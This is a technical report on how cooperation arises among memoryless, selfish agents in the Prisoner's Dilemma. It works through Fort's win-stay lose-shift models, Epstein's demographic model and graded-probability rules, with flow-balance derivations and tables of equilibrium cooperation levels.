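# Cooperation among memoryless selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in mixed populations and on lattices

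## The game, the agents and the two kinds of updating rule

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Economists, biologists and physicists use the game to study how cooperation can arise among selfish individuals. The usual explanations assume that players remember how a partner behaved last time or can tell a cooperator from a defector on sight. A smaller line of work studies agents that keep no record of past rounds, recognise nobody and follow one simple rule that reacts to payoffs. In some of these models, a steady share of the population still cooperates.

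The game dates from 1950. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

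### The four payoffs

Four letters stand for what a player can earn. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one of them defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The standard payoffs, which Axelrod's well-known computer tournaments also used, are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
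|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Agent defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. A player can work this out from its own four payoffs, without assuming anything about the partner's intelligence or intentions. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game.

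Many authors add a second condition, 2R > S + T, usually to ensure that two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With the standard payoffs, taking turns averages 2.5 a round and steady cooperation 3. The condition also matters when strangers meet only once and cannot take turns. If a fraction c of a large population cooperates and partners meet at random, the average payoff is c²R + c(1−c)(S+T) + (1−c)²P. Its slope at c = 1 is 2R − (S+T), so the condition guarantees that the last few defectors lower the average. If 2R were less than S + T, the average would be highest with some defectors left. With the standard payoffs the average is 1 + 3c − c², which increases throughout from 1 at c = 0 to 3 at c = 1.

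### Agents without memory

In this report, a memoryless agent carries forward only its current action or its current probability of cooperating, and keeps no record of rounds or partners. The term is a slight exaggeration. Fort (2003) acknowledges in a footnote to *Cooperation with random interactions and without memory or "tags"* that the agents do remember the previous interaction, and that it might be more precise to say they use "no explicit long term memory".

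The concession is correct, but I does not change much about the models.

An agent that has just cooperated and earned 0 can infer that its partner defected, so it briefly has a full account of the last round. It uses the payoff to choose its next action, then discards it. It keeps only one bit, whether to cooperate or defect, and its next partner is almost certainly a stranger. A later paper on the same rule, *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, uses the more careful wording "neither long term memory nor tags". Other authors use "memoryless" differently. In *Statistical Physics of the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory-Aware Agents* (2015), it describes agents that do not add up their payoffs over time.

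*Exploring the cooperative regimes in a model of agents without memory* defines selfish individuals as those who pursue exclusively their own benefit. In practice, this means that the updating rule changes an agent's behaviour only in response to its own earnings, or to a comparison of them with someone else's, and not out of concern for a partner's losses. The agent does not work out what would be best for it; if it did, it would always defect. "Self-organised" means that, after a transitional period, many separate encounters bring c to a steady value without any agent aiming at that value or anyone directing the process.

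Such agents cannot use two better-known routes to cooperation. One is tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments in the early 1980s, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats the opponent's last move. It works because the same two players meet again, so a player who defects now can be punished later. In a randomly mixed population of 1,000, the size Fort uses, an agent has a 1 in 999 chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row, and it would not recognise that partner anyway.

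Tags are visible marks that let agents discriminate without any history. Agents cooperate with those who carry the mark and defect against everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small group that uses such a "secret handshake" can take over a population of defectors, but a mutant that gives the handshake and then defects can take over the group in turn. Researchers still work on tags, for example in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025). Fort's agents have no tags, so a cooperator cannot withhold cooperation when it meets a defector.

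### Switching and copying

Under a switching rule, an agent compares its latest payoff with a reference payoff, keeps its action if it did at least that well, and changes it otherwise. This rule is also called win-stay lose-shift or Pavlov. Rapoport and Chammah, who identified it early in the history of game theory, called it "simpleton". Under a copying rule, an agent adopts the action of a partner or neighbour whose payoff was higher than its own.

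Take a cooperator that meets a defector, with the standard payoffs and a reference payoff of 2.25, the average of the four. The cooperator earns 0 and the defector 5. With the switching rule, the cooperator has fallen short of 2.25 and turns to defection, while the defector has cleared it and carries on. With the copying rule, the cooperator sees that its partner earned more and copies it, and the defector has no reason to change. Either way the encounter leaves two defectors. The rules part company when two defectors meet:

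| Encounter | Payoffs | Result of switching | Result of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 3 and 3 | Two cooperators | Two cooperators |
| Cooperator and defector | 0 and 5 | Two defectors | Two defectors |
| Two defectors | 1 and 1 | Two cooperators | Two defectors |

Copying can spread only an action that somebody already plays. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, call such rules imitative, and call a rule innovative if it can introduce an action that nobody in the population is playing. Switching is innovative, because when everyone defects, the first two agents to meet will both start to cooperate. Under copying, universal defection is an absorbing state, which the population can enter but never leave.

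Fort suggests that the switching rule is a stricter kind of copying, in which an agent imitates the partner who did best, provided that partner earned at least the average of the four payoffs. This covers the first two rows of the table but not the third, where both agents defect and neither earns enough to be copied. The agents need a further instruction to change their action when nobody qualifies, and new cooperation comes from this instruction.

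Copying rules also vary in how strongly they respond to differences in payoff. With unconditional imitation, an agent always copies the action of the highest earner in its neighbourhood. With proportional imitation, it picks one other agent at random and, if that agent earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the gap. If the largest possible gap is 5, a cooperator that earned 3 and picks a defector that earned 5 copies it with probability 2/5. The Fermi rule, which *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* uses, sets the probability at 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other agent's payoff minus one's own and β is the sensitivity to payoffs. Under this rule, agents occasionally copy a lower earner. With β = 1, a cooperator that earned 0 copies a defector that earned 5 with probability 0.993, and the defector copies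 the cooperator with probability 0.007.

### Who meets whom, and who revises when

In a randomly mixed population every agent is equally likely to meet every other, so a mean-field calculation can treat each partner as a random draw from the population. On a lattice each agent occupies a fixed site and plays only its neighbours, usually the nearest four or the surrounding eight. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours therefore earns 12 a round even if only a tenth of the whole population cooperates, whereas four random encounters in the same population would earn it 1.2 on average.

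*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which all agents revise at every time step under synchronous updating and exactly one does under asynchronous updating. This report also counts Fort's model as asynchronous, although both agents that have just played revise. The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* simulates synchronous updating on a computer in two passes. Every agent first works out its next action and stores it, and then all of them switch. Without the storage step, agents processed later would react to changes that agents processed earlier had just made.

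Whether agents update all at once or one at a time can decide the outcome. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance objected that social systems seldom have a global clock. When they reran Nowak and May's lattice model updating one agent at a time, universal defection replaced the lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. Synchronous updating is still used, partly because it simplifies the mathematics. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) adopts it for a four-neighbour lattice because its method of analysis depends on the regularity of simultaneous revision.

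### The baseline: cooperation dies out

In a large, randomly mixed population with the standard payoffs, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability c and earns 3, and otherwise earns 0, so its expected payoff is 3c. A defector earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so its expected payoff is 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c. Defectors therefore do better than cooperators by 1 + c on average, whatever the value of c, and the difference grows as cooperators become more common.

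The replicator equation turns this lead into a forecast. It makes the share of each action grow at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the population average. Here it gives

dc/dt = c[3c − (1 + 3c − c²)] = −c(1 − c)(1 + c).

The right-hand side is negative for every c strictly between 0 and 1. Universal cooperation is a resting point only because there is no defector to copy. If a few defectors appear, their number at first grows exponentially at rate T − R = 2. The equation can be solved exactly, with c/√(1−c²) shrinking in proportion to e^(−t). A population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 50% after about 2.5 units of time and to 1% after about 6.6. Average income falls from nearly 3 to nearly 1, even though the agents who change are always copying someone better off.

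This result holds for more than one copying rule. *When Less is More* (2025) derives the replicator equation for large populations from a rule under which agents copy only those who earned more. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) derives the same equation from a rule that sometimes lets an agent copy someone who earned less. Roca and colleagues conclude that for the Prisoner's Dilemma under these dynamics, "Cooperation is simply not possible."

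They list the equation's assumptions: an infinite population, random meetings, no mutation, and change in proportion to payoff differences. They also say that in a well-mixed population the choice of updating rule does not generally change the outcome. That is fair for the rules they consider, which are copying rules and best response (an agent calculates which action has the highest payoff against its current neighbours, which in this game is always defection). They do not consider switching, and Fort's switching agents keep c at one half under random mixing.

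### Epstein's Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma

An earlier model, from Epstein's *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided the baseline in a different way. It was a counterexample to Robert Frank's argument that "when cooperators and defectors look alike, genuine cooperation cannot emerge". Its agents have neither tags nor memory of past encounters. Each inherits a fixed action from its parent, so the mix of actions changes only through births and deaths.

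The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around. On its turn, an agent moves to a random adjacent site and plays a random neighbour, with payoffs T = 6, R = 5, P = −5 and S = −6. Payoffs accumulate as wealth. An agent whose wealth falls below zero dies, and one whose wealth passes 10 produces a child on a free neighbouring site and gives it 6 units. (Because of this running total, Epstein's agents have a memory in the 2015 paper's sense.) Epstein started with 100 agents with random positions and actions, and ran the model 30 times. At step 500 there were on average 779 cooperators and 121 defectors. Together they filled all 900 sites, so agents had almost no room to move. Movement brings the first cooperators together, but after that their success probably depends mostly on their location.

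Cooperators also persisted when half of all children took the opposite action to their parent's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each child is then equally likely to cooperate or defect, so births keep producing cooperators regardless of how well cooperators do.

The population went to pure defection when Epstein replaced local encounters with random pairing, and also when he kept the grid but added 6 to every payoff. Adding 6 leaves the order of the payoffs and the replicator equation unchanged, but agents no longer die of poverty. In the original version, a newborn defector with 6 units dies after two encounters with other defectors, so clusters of defectors die out and leave space for cooperators. Cooperators can still win without negative payoffs, however. With 10 added to every payoff and a maximum lifetime of 10 cycles, they took over the whole grid.

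## Switching after a poor payoff in a randomly mixed population

Fort's switching agents keep half the population cooperating without the grid, births and deaths that Epstein's cooperators needed. The calculation of that figure is short enough to check by hand, so it is fairly easy to find out which assumptions produce it.

### One encounter, step by step

Each agent starts at random as a cooperator or a defector. At every time step, the program draws two agents, who play a single game. Each player then compares its payoff with a reference payoff to decide whether to keep or change its action.

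An agent's reference payoff is the larger of the payoff it expects and μ, the mean of the four payoffs, (R + S + T + P)/4. An agent does not know how many others cooperate, so it assumes that everybody behaves as it does. A cooperator therefore expects R and a defector expects P. For the standard payoffs, μ is 2.25, so the reference payoff is 3 for a cooperator and 2.25 for a defector.

| First agent | Second agent | Payoffs | Reference payoffs | Actions afterwards |
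|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | Both cooperate |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 | 3 and 2.25 | Both defect |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 | 2.25 and 3 | Both defect |
| Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | 2.25 and 2.25 | Both cooperate |

In every row, an agent keeps its action if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's own estimate does not affect whether it switches, so every payoff could be compared with μ alone. A cooperator earns either R or S. S is the lowest of the four payoffs and is below μ, while R is at least the larger of R and μ exactly when it is at least μ. A defector's T always exceeds μ, and its P is good enough only if P is at least μ.

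If μ were deleted instead, no agent would ever turn from defection to cooperation, because a defector that expects P and earns P has no reason to change. Fort and Viola, in *Self-organization in a simple model of adaptive agents playing 2×2 games*, say they included μ so that the rule would cover a wider range of situations than Pavlov. Fort's agents in *Cooperation and Self-Regulation in a Model of Agents Playing Different Games* do without μ, but they have graded probabilities of cooperating, which the next section covers.

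### Why the share settles at one half

If a fraction c of the population cooperates, two randomly drawn agents are both defectors with probability (1−c)², and their encounter adds two cooperators to the population. They are a mixed pair with probability 2c(1−c), and their encounter removes one. Two cooperators change nothing. The population is in balance when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

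2(1−c)² = 2c(1−c).

The roots are c = 1/2 and c = 1. To see which of them the population moves towards, subtract the loss from the gain. The expected change in the number of cooperators per encounter is

2(1−c)² − 2c(1−c) = 2(1−c)(1−2c).

Cooperation grows when the fraction of cooperators is below 1/2, where both factors are positive, and shrinks when it is between 1/2 and 1, where the second factor is negative. So 1/2 is a stable fixed point and 1 is an unstable one. A population of only cooperators would stay that way, but a single defector would turn its first partner into a defector, and defectors would then multiply until they made up half the population.

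The agents that change their action are those that have just met a defector, and they are a fair sample of the population. Most of them are therefore switching away from the majority action, which is why c falls when most agents cooperate and rises when most defect.

The fraction of cooperators, c, approaches one half quickly. If one unit of time is the period in which each agent plays one game on average (500 encounters in a population of 1,000), then dc/dt = (1−c)(1−2c), and the ratio (1−2c)/(1−c) shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). A population that starts with no cooperators has 39% after one unit and 49% after a little over three. One that starts with 90% falls to 55% after about 3.6 units. Fort's simulations, averaged over 1,000 runs, started from 0, 10, 25, 75 and 90% cooperators and all finished at one half.

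Agents keep switching after the population settles at c = 1/2. Each agent meets a defector in half of its games and changes its action after each one, so its sequence of actions looks like a series of coin tosses. The number of cooperators also fluctuates slightly by chance, with a standard deviation of about 19 around 500 in a population of 1,000.

Average income at this point is 2.25 a game, compared with 3 under full cooperation and 1 under full defection. It equals μ because half the population cooperates, so an agent receives each of the four payoffs a quarter of the time. *Exploring the cooperative regimes in a model of agents without memory* shows that average income at this level of cooperation equals the mean of the four payoffs, whatever their values.

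The agents cooperate exactly as often, and earn exactly as much, as they would if they ignored their payoffs and chose each move by tossing a coin. They still earn more than twice what they would if everyone defected, and they reach this level even from a start with no cooperators, using a rule that responds only to an agent's own earnings.

At c = 1/2 in Fort's model, half of the players fall short of their target payoff in any round. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026), however, observes that populations of this general kind, in which players change action according to the gap between their payoff and a target, spend a lot of time in states where most players reach their target. In Fort's model, everyone is satisfied only under full cooperation, which a finite population eventually reaches by chance.

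### When cooperation survives

The derivation used the sizes of the payoffs only to decide who keeps an action and who changes it. For this, it needed only R ≥ μ, so that mutual cooperators are satisfied, and P < μ, so that mutual defectors are dissatisfied.

The usual definition of the game guarantees the first. If 2R > S + T, the four payoffs add up to less than R + 2R + P, which is less than 4R because P is below R. Their mean is therefore always below R. That leaves P < μ as the only condition, and multiplying it out gives

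R + S + T > 3P.

The standard payoffs pass easily, with 8 on the left and 3 on the right. P could rise to almost 2.67 before cooperation failed.

Fort does not point out that the condition P < μ has an economic meaning. Average income is μ when half the population cooperates and P when everybody defects, so the condition holds exactly when agents earn more on average with half of them cooperating than with all of them defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas where cooperation dies out under this rule, agents earn at least as much by all defecting as they would if half of them cooperated, though still less than R.

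Fort's example of failure is (R,S,T,P) = (4,0,5,3), which is a proper Prisoner's Dilemma because 5 > 4 > 3 > 0 and 8 > 5. The mean is 3, so two defectors earn exactly the reference payoff and don't switch. Mixed pairs still remove cooperators, but nothing produces new ones, and the balance equation becomes 0 = 2c(1−c), with roots 0 and 1. Cooperation declines at every value of c in between, so the population ends in full defection.

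This example lies on the boundary, because both sides of the condition equal 9. If P were 2.9 instead of 3, μ would be 2.975, mutual defectors would be dissatisfied again, and c would go to one half. A change of a few per cent in one payoff moves the population between no cooperation and 50%, while much larger changes elsewhere have no effect. People do not seem to behave like this. Fort and Viola concede that in human experiments the level of cooperation depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs, and that their rule would have to change to capture this.

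### Other payoffs and the golden-ratio values

Fort and Viola extended the flow balance to any game with two players and two actions. They assign a number to each of the four situations an agent can be in, equal to 1 if the agent changes its action there and 0 if it keeps it. Thus a_CD belongs to a cooperator that has met a defector, a_DC to a defector that has met a cooperator, and a_CC and a_DD to agents that have met their own kind. The flow from cooperation to defection is proportional to a_CC c² + a_CD c(1−c), and the flow back to a_DC c(1−c) + a_DD (1−c)². Setting them equal gives

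(a_CC − a_CD + a_DC − a_DD)c² + (a_CD − a_DC + 2a_DD)c − a_DD = 0.

There are sixteen ways to fill in the four numbers, although some cannot arise from real payoffs, since four payoffs cannot all lie below their own mean. This report finds that four lead to full defection, four to full cooperation and four to one half. One leads to (3−√5)/2, or about 0.38, and one to (√5−1)/2, or about 0.62, the shares into which the golden ratio divides a line. In the remaining two, the flows cancel at every value of c, and the population stays roughly where it started.

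A Prisoner's Dilemma can reach only three of the five values. T is always the highest payoff and S the lowest, so a_DC is 0 and a_CD is 1, and everything depends on where μ falls in relation to R and P. The third value appears once the condition 2R > S + T no longer applies. Take (2,0,9,1), where the temptation is so large that μ is 3 and even mutual cooperators, earning 2, are dissatisfied. Two cooperators now become two defectors, and the balance is

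2(1−c)² = 2c² + 2c(1−c).

The right-hand side simplifies to 2c, so c² − 3c + 1 = 0 and c = 0.38. The gain is larger than the loss when c is below this value and smaller when c is above it, so the population settles at 0.38 from any starting point.

| Payoffs (R,S,T,P) | Mean μ | Who changes action | c settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0,5,1) | 2.25 | Anyone who met a defector | 0.50 |
| (4,0,5,3) | 3 | Cooperators who met a defector | 0 |
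| (2,0,9,1) | 3 | All cooperators, and defectors who met a defector | 0.38 |
| (2,9,0,1), not a Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | All defectors, and cooperators who met a cooperator | 0.62 |

These figures were calculated for this report and disagree with the published papers in two places. Fort's 2003 paper gives zero cooperation for every case in which R is below μ. That cannot be right under the ordering T > R > P > S, because P is then also below μ, so mutual defectors always switch to cooperation and c settles at 0.38. Fort and Viola's general equation corrects this mistake, but the caption to their figure of the five equilibria appears to have swapped two labels, giving 0.62 for (2,0,9,1) and 0.38 for (2,9,0,1).

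In the game (2,0,9,1), more cooperation also doesn't necessarily make agents better off. Their average income is about 2.80 at c = 0.38, but would be only 2 under full cooperation.

Fort and Viola write that an agent keeps its action when it earns exactly the reference payoff, but under their formula it changes. Taken literally, the formula predicts one half for (4,0,5,3), while the written rule and Fort's earlier paper both give zero.

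Fort's most surprising example, the payoffs (0,3,4,5), also depends on a tie. This is not a dilemma, since two defectors get the highest payoff. Ordinary Pavlov leads to universal defection, while Fort's rule gives c = 1/2. The agent's estimate matters for once here, because a defector that earns 4 against a cooperator had expected 5 and changes its action. The cooperator earns 3, exactly the mean, and stays. But if S is lowered from 3 to 2.9, the mean becomes 2.975 and the cooperator changes as well. Mixed pairs then merely exchange roles, pairs of cooperators still turn to defection, and c declines to zero.

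### The choice of reference payoff

The main objection to the model is that its cooperation depends on an arbitrary reference, the mean of the four payoffs. Defectors switch to cooperation only because the payoff from mutual defection, 1, is below the mean, 2.25, and nothing in the game gives an agent a reason to aim for 2.25. Fort admits in a footnote that the choice is "quite arbitrary", and replies that cooperation depends only on two payoffs being above the reference and two below it.

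For the standard payoffs the reply is easy to test. Give every agent the same fixed reference payoff A and work out the balance for each range:

| Reference payoff A | Payoffs that satisfy an agent | c settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | All four | Its starting value |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 1, 3 and 5 | 0 |
| Above 1, up to 3 | 3 and 5 | 0.50 |
| Above 3, up to 5 | 5 only | 0.38 |
| Above 5 | None | 0.50 |

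So Fort is right that the exact figure of 2.25 is unimportant. Any level above 1 and up to 3 gives the same result, and a higher level still leaves some cooperation. But agents must be dissatisfied with mutual defection, which is a substantial assumption. Fort and Pérez (2005), in *The Fate of Spatial Dilemmas with Different Fuzzy Measures of Success*, call the three middle rows modest, balanced and ambitious. Agents with a modest reference payoff are just as selfish as those with a balanced one, but a population of modest agents ends in full defection.

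The figure of one half also depends on a sharp division between good and bad payoffs. Fort and Pérez softened this division by having agents always keep their action after T, keep it with probability 2/3 after R and 1/3 after P, and never keep it after S. A third of cooperators now switch to defection after mutual cooperation, and a third of defectors keep defecting after mutual defection. The flow balance becomes c²/3 + c(1−c) = 2(1−c)²/3, or 4c² − 7c + 2 = 0, which gives c ≈ 0.36. The reference level is still balanced, with two payoffs more good than bad, but cooperation falls by more than a quarter.

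Fort's model also assumes that agents judge an action by their latest payoff, which comes from a single encounter. This matters because a defector does better than a cooperator on average but still sometimes gets a poor payoff. Suppose each agent instead played many partners before deciding, and compared its average payoff with 2.25. Cooperators would average 3c and defectors 1 + 4c. Below c = 0.3125 both would be dissatisfied, and c would rise because most of the agents switching would be defectors. Between 0.3125 and 0.75 only cooperators would be dissatisfied, so c would fall. If agents revised one at a time, c would therefore settle at about 0.31, unless it started at 0.75 or more, in which case everyone would be satisfied and c would not change. The exact reference payoff would matter for agents who judge by averages, since a value of 2.5 would move the resting point to 0.375.

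Published models that use average payoffs add noise, so that agents sometimes change a successful action or keep a failing one. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate*, study a version of the game in which cooperating costs the agent ρ and gives its partner 1. When agents respond only weakly to payoffs, with sensitivity β, the cooperating share is approximately 1/2 − βρ/8, which does not depend on the reference payoff. This offers Fort only limited support, because agents choose either action with equal probability at β = 0, and any response to payoffs lowers cooperation below one half.

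In *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016) let the reference payoff follow the average income of an agent's neighbours or of the whole population. In the randomly mixed case, defectors always earn more than the average, so they switch to cooperation only by mistake, and cooperation survives largely because of such errors. Solving their equation for R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = 1.5 gives about 33% cooperators when their noise parameter is 0.1 and about 17% when it is 0.01. Two of the payoff definitions printed before the equation seem to be swapped, but the equation itself is correct.

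A reference payoff that follows the population's average income is more plausible than a fixed one, since an agent that has earned 1 in every game has little reason to keep expecting 2.25. With the standard payoffs, average income lies strictly between 1 and 3 whenever both actions are present, so if Fort's model used such a reference, agents would switch in the same situations as before and c would still move to one half. But universal defection would become an absorbing state, because everyone would earn 1 and expect 1, so cooperation could no longer arise in a population of defectors.

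Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, analysed a similar population, with new partners every period and a common reference payoff that follows a statistic such as average income. The more dissatisfied agents are, the higher the rate at which they change action. If they respond strongly enough, the share that cooperates settles at a constant level below one half. This is probably because a cooperator who meets a defector receives S, which is further below the reference than the P a defector receives against another defector, so disappointed cooperators switch faster than disappointed defectors.

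The strongest evidence that the choice of reference payoff matters comes from *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001). Posch kept random partners and the bare switching rule, but let agents use someone else's last payoff as their reference. In one version, an agent changes its action if the partner it is about to play earned more in its previous game. Mixed pairs gradually disappear. After that, a defector coming from mutual defection switches to cooperation when it meets a cooperator coming from mutual cooperation, because the cooperator earned more. Agents keep defecting only when both members of a pair come from mutual defection, so a share p of such agents shrinks to p² in the next round, and the population ends in full cooperation.

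In the other version, the agent compares its payoff with that of a random third party and then plays someone else. An exploited cooperator has the lowest possible payoff, so it nearly always finds that the third party did better and switches to defection. A defector coming from mutual defection finds a better-off third party only with probability c, the share of cooperators, so it switches less often as cooperation declines. Each round changes c to c(1 − 2c² + 2c³), and cooperation falls to zero. The first version leads to full cooperation, even though it has the same game, random meetings and rule of switching after a disappointing payoff.

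## Agents with a graded probability of cooperating

Fort also built two models in which each agent k has a probability p_k of cooperating, from 0 to 1, instead of a fixed action. The agent revises p_k after each game. Fort's reasons for the change are that people's levels of cooperation seem to vary continuously and that their behaviour has a random component that a deterministic rule leaves out.

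The two models differ only in how an agent revises its probability of cooperating. Rule A comes from *Exploring the cooperative regimes in a model of agents without memory*, a 2002 preprint that became Fort's *Exploring the cooperative regimes in an agent-based model* (2003). Rule B comes from a paper Fort published in *Physical Review E* in 2003. With the standard payoffs, both papers report an average probability of 0.5, the same level as under the two-action switching rule, but only rule B moves the population to that value.

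### What an agent expects to earn

As in the two-action model, an agent assumes that everybody behaves as it does. It therefore expects what it would earn on average against a copy of itself. Two copies that each cooperate with probability p are like two random members of a population in which a fraction p cooperates, so the estimate is the earlier formula for average income with p in place of c:

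p²R + p(1−p)(S+T) + (1−p)²P.

With the standard payoffs, when two agents that each cooperate with probability p meet, each expects a payoff of 1 + 3p − p². This rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, and is 2.44 at p = 0.6.

A payoff is good if it is at least as large as the estimate. With the standard payoffs, the estimate always lies between 1 and 3, so payoffs of 3 and 5 are always good and 0 is always poor. A payoff of 1 is poor unless p is 0. An agent with p above 0 therefore gets a good payoff when its partner cooperates and a poor one when its partner defects.

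### The two rules

Under rule A, an agent raises p after a good payoff and lowers it after a poor one. Under rule B, it keeps p after a good payoff, and after a poor one moves p away from the action it has just played. Whenever p moves, the program picks the new value at random, with equal probability for every point between the old value and the relevant end of the scale. For an agent with p = 0.6, the rules work like this:

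| Agent | Partner | Payoff | New p under rule A | New p under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | Between 0.6 and 1 | 0.6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | Between 0 and 0.6 | Between 0 and 0.6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | Between 0.6 and 1 | 0.6 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | Between 0 and 0.6 | Between 0.6 and 1 |

(The published description of rule B swaps the two intervals, but this must be a slip, because an agent cannot decrease p by choosing a value between p and 1.)

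Rule B is a graded version of win-stay lose-shift. Rule A is odder, because an agent that defects becomes less likely to defect again after earning 5, the highest payoff in the game, and more likely to after earning only 1. The preprint calls the rule "quite arbitrary" but justifies it as a kind of indirect reciprocity, in which an agent treats the next stranger as the last one treated it. That description is fair, but it fits poorly with calling the agents selfish.

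Fort ran both models with 1,000 agents, who were paired at random and started with probabilities of cooperating drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Runs lasted between 100,000 and a million encounters, with each agent playing about 2,000 games in the longest runs. The published averages come from 100 runs for rule A and 500 for rule B.

### Whether the population organises itself

Fort describes both populations as self-organising into their final state. Since the starting probabilities already average 0.5, a final average of 0.5 could mean either that something drives the average to that level or that nothing changes it. The two calculations below, made for this report, give opposite answers.

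Take rule A first. Suppose an agent with probability p meets a partner with probability q. With probability q the partner cooperates and p rises, on average by half the distance to 1. Otherwise p falls, on average by half its value. The expected change is

q(1−p)/2 − (1−q)p/2 = (q−p)/2.

So the agent moves, on average, halfway towards its partner. The partner's expected change is (p−q)/2, which cancels the agent's, so the expected population average stays the same after every encounter. The reported 0.5 is the average at the start. A population that began at 0.8 would still average 0.8 over many runs.

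According to the preprint, the mechanism is that an agent whose probability of cooperating is too high gets exploited and lowers it. This holds for an individual agent, whose probability is pulled towards those of the rest of the population, but nothing pulls the population as a whole towards any particular level.

The same behaviour occurs in the voter model, in which a randomly chosen individual adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains that the average opinion over many runs stays constant, but every run of a finite population ends in consensus. Under rule A, the population average also drifts within a single run. In a population of 1,000 that starts at 0.5, this average should have a standard deviation across runs of about 0.15 after 200,000 encounters and 0.3 after a million. Averaging 100 runs hides most of this drift and makes the population look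 settled.

Under rule B, an agent revises only if its partner defects, which happens with probability 1−q. With probability p it had cooperated, and p falls by p/2 on average. With probability 1−p it had defected, and p rises by (1−p)/2 on average. The expected change is

(1−q)[(1−p)² − p²]/2 = (1−q)(1−2p)/2.

Averaged over random partners, this is (1−c)(1−2p)/2, which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. For the whole population it becomes (1−c)(1−2c)/2, half the rate of change under the two-action rule. A population that starts at 0.9 therefore takes about 7.2 games per agent to fall to 0.55, instead of 3.6. The term "self-organised" is accurate here because the population returns to 0.5 from almost any starting point.

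The two exceptions are absorbing states. If every p is exactly 1, nobody meets a defector, so nobody revises p. If every p is exactly 0, everyone expects and earns 1, so nobody revises p then either. But if everyone starts at p = 0.001, a payoff of 1 is just below the estimate, and cooperation grows quickly.

Rule B pulls the population to one half because each time a partner defects, the agent in effect draws a new p at random. An agent with a high p is likely to have cooperated, and so to lower its p, while one with a low p is likely to raise it. These odds balance exactly, so the new p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the old one was, and its average is one half. Ladjimi and Peigné (2017) give this as an example in *Iterated function systems with place dependent probabilities*, their study of a point that jumps at random to the left or right on a line.

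### What an average of 0.5 conceals

*Exploring the cooperative regimes in a model of agents without memory* includes histograms of p for rule A. With the standard payoffs, the distribution has two peaks, one at 0 and one at 1. An average of 0.5 in this case therefore describes a population divided between near-certain cooperators and near-certain defectors, rather than agents who each cooperate half the time.

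If the population average is one half, an agent under rule A is equally likely to jump up or down, and lands at a random point on that side of its current position. McKinlay (2015), in *On beta distributed limits of iterated linear random functions*, collects the results for this process. The position p follows a beta distribution if the odds of jumping up or down are fixed, and the arcsine law if they are even. The arcsine density, 1/(π√(p(1−p))), is lowest in the middle and grows without limit at both ends. Under rule B the distribution is flat.

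Fort and Viola studied another graded version that also averages 0.5. In theirs, an agent works out from its payoff a rough estimate q of its partner's probability, and then changes p by (1−q)(1−2p) instead of drawing a random value. With the standard payoffs, every game either leaves an agent's distance from one half unchanged or shrinks it, so by this report's calculation all agents end up at one half. (When Fort and Viola expand the population version, (1−c)(1−2c), they print 1 − 3c + c². The last term should be 2c², since the printed version would put the resting point at 0.38.)

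| Model | Agents with p below 0.1 | Agents with p from 0.4 to 0.6 | Agents with p above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Rule B | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Fort and Viola | None | All | None |

In all three populations, an agent's partner is drawn at random and cooperates half the time. The differences show only in how individual agents behave from game to game. Under rule A, an agent often takes the same action several games in a row.

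Under rule A, agents move between the two peaks. An agent near 1 stays there only while its partners cooperate, and the first defection resets its p to a random lower value. This turnover also explains Fort's finding that accumulated earnings are almost the same at every level of p. Fort considers this finding consistent with agents adapting to improve their income. But when half of all partners cooperate, an agent earns 3 − 1.5p per game on average, so at any given time agents near 0 are earning twice as much as those near 1. Their accumulated earnings match because every agent spends time at both ends, and they would match even if adapting raised nobody's income.

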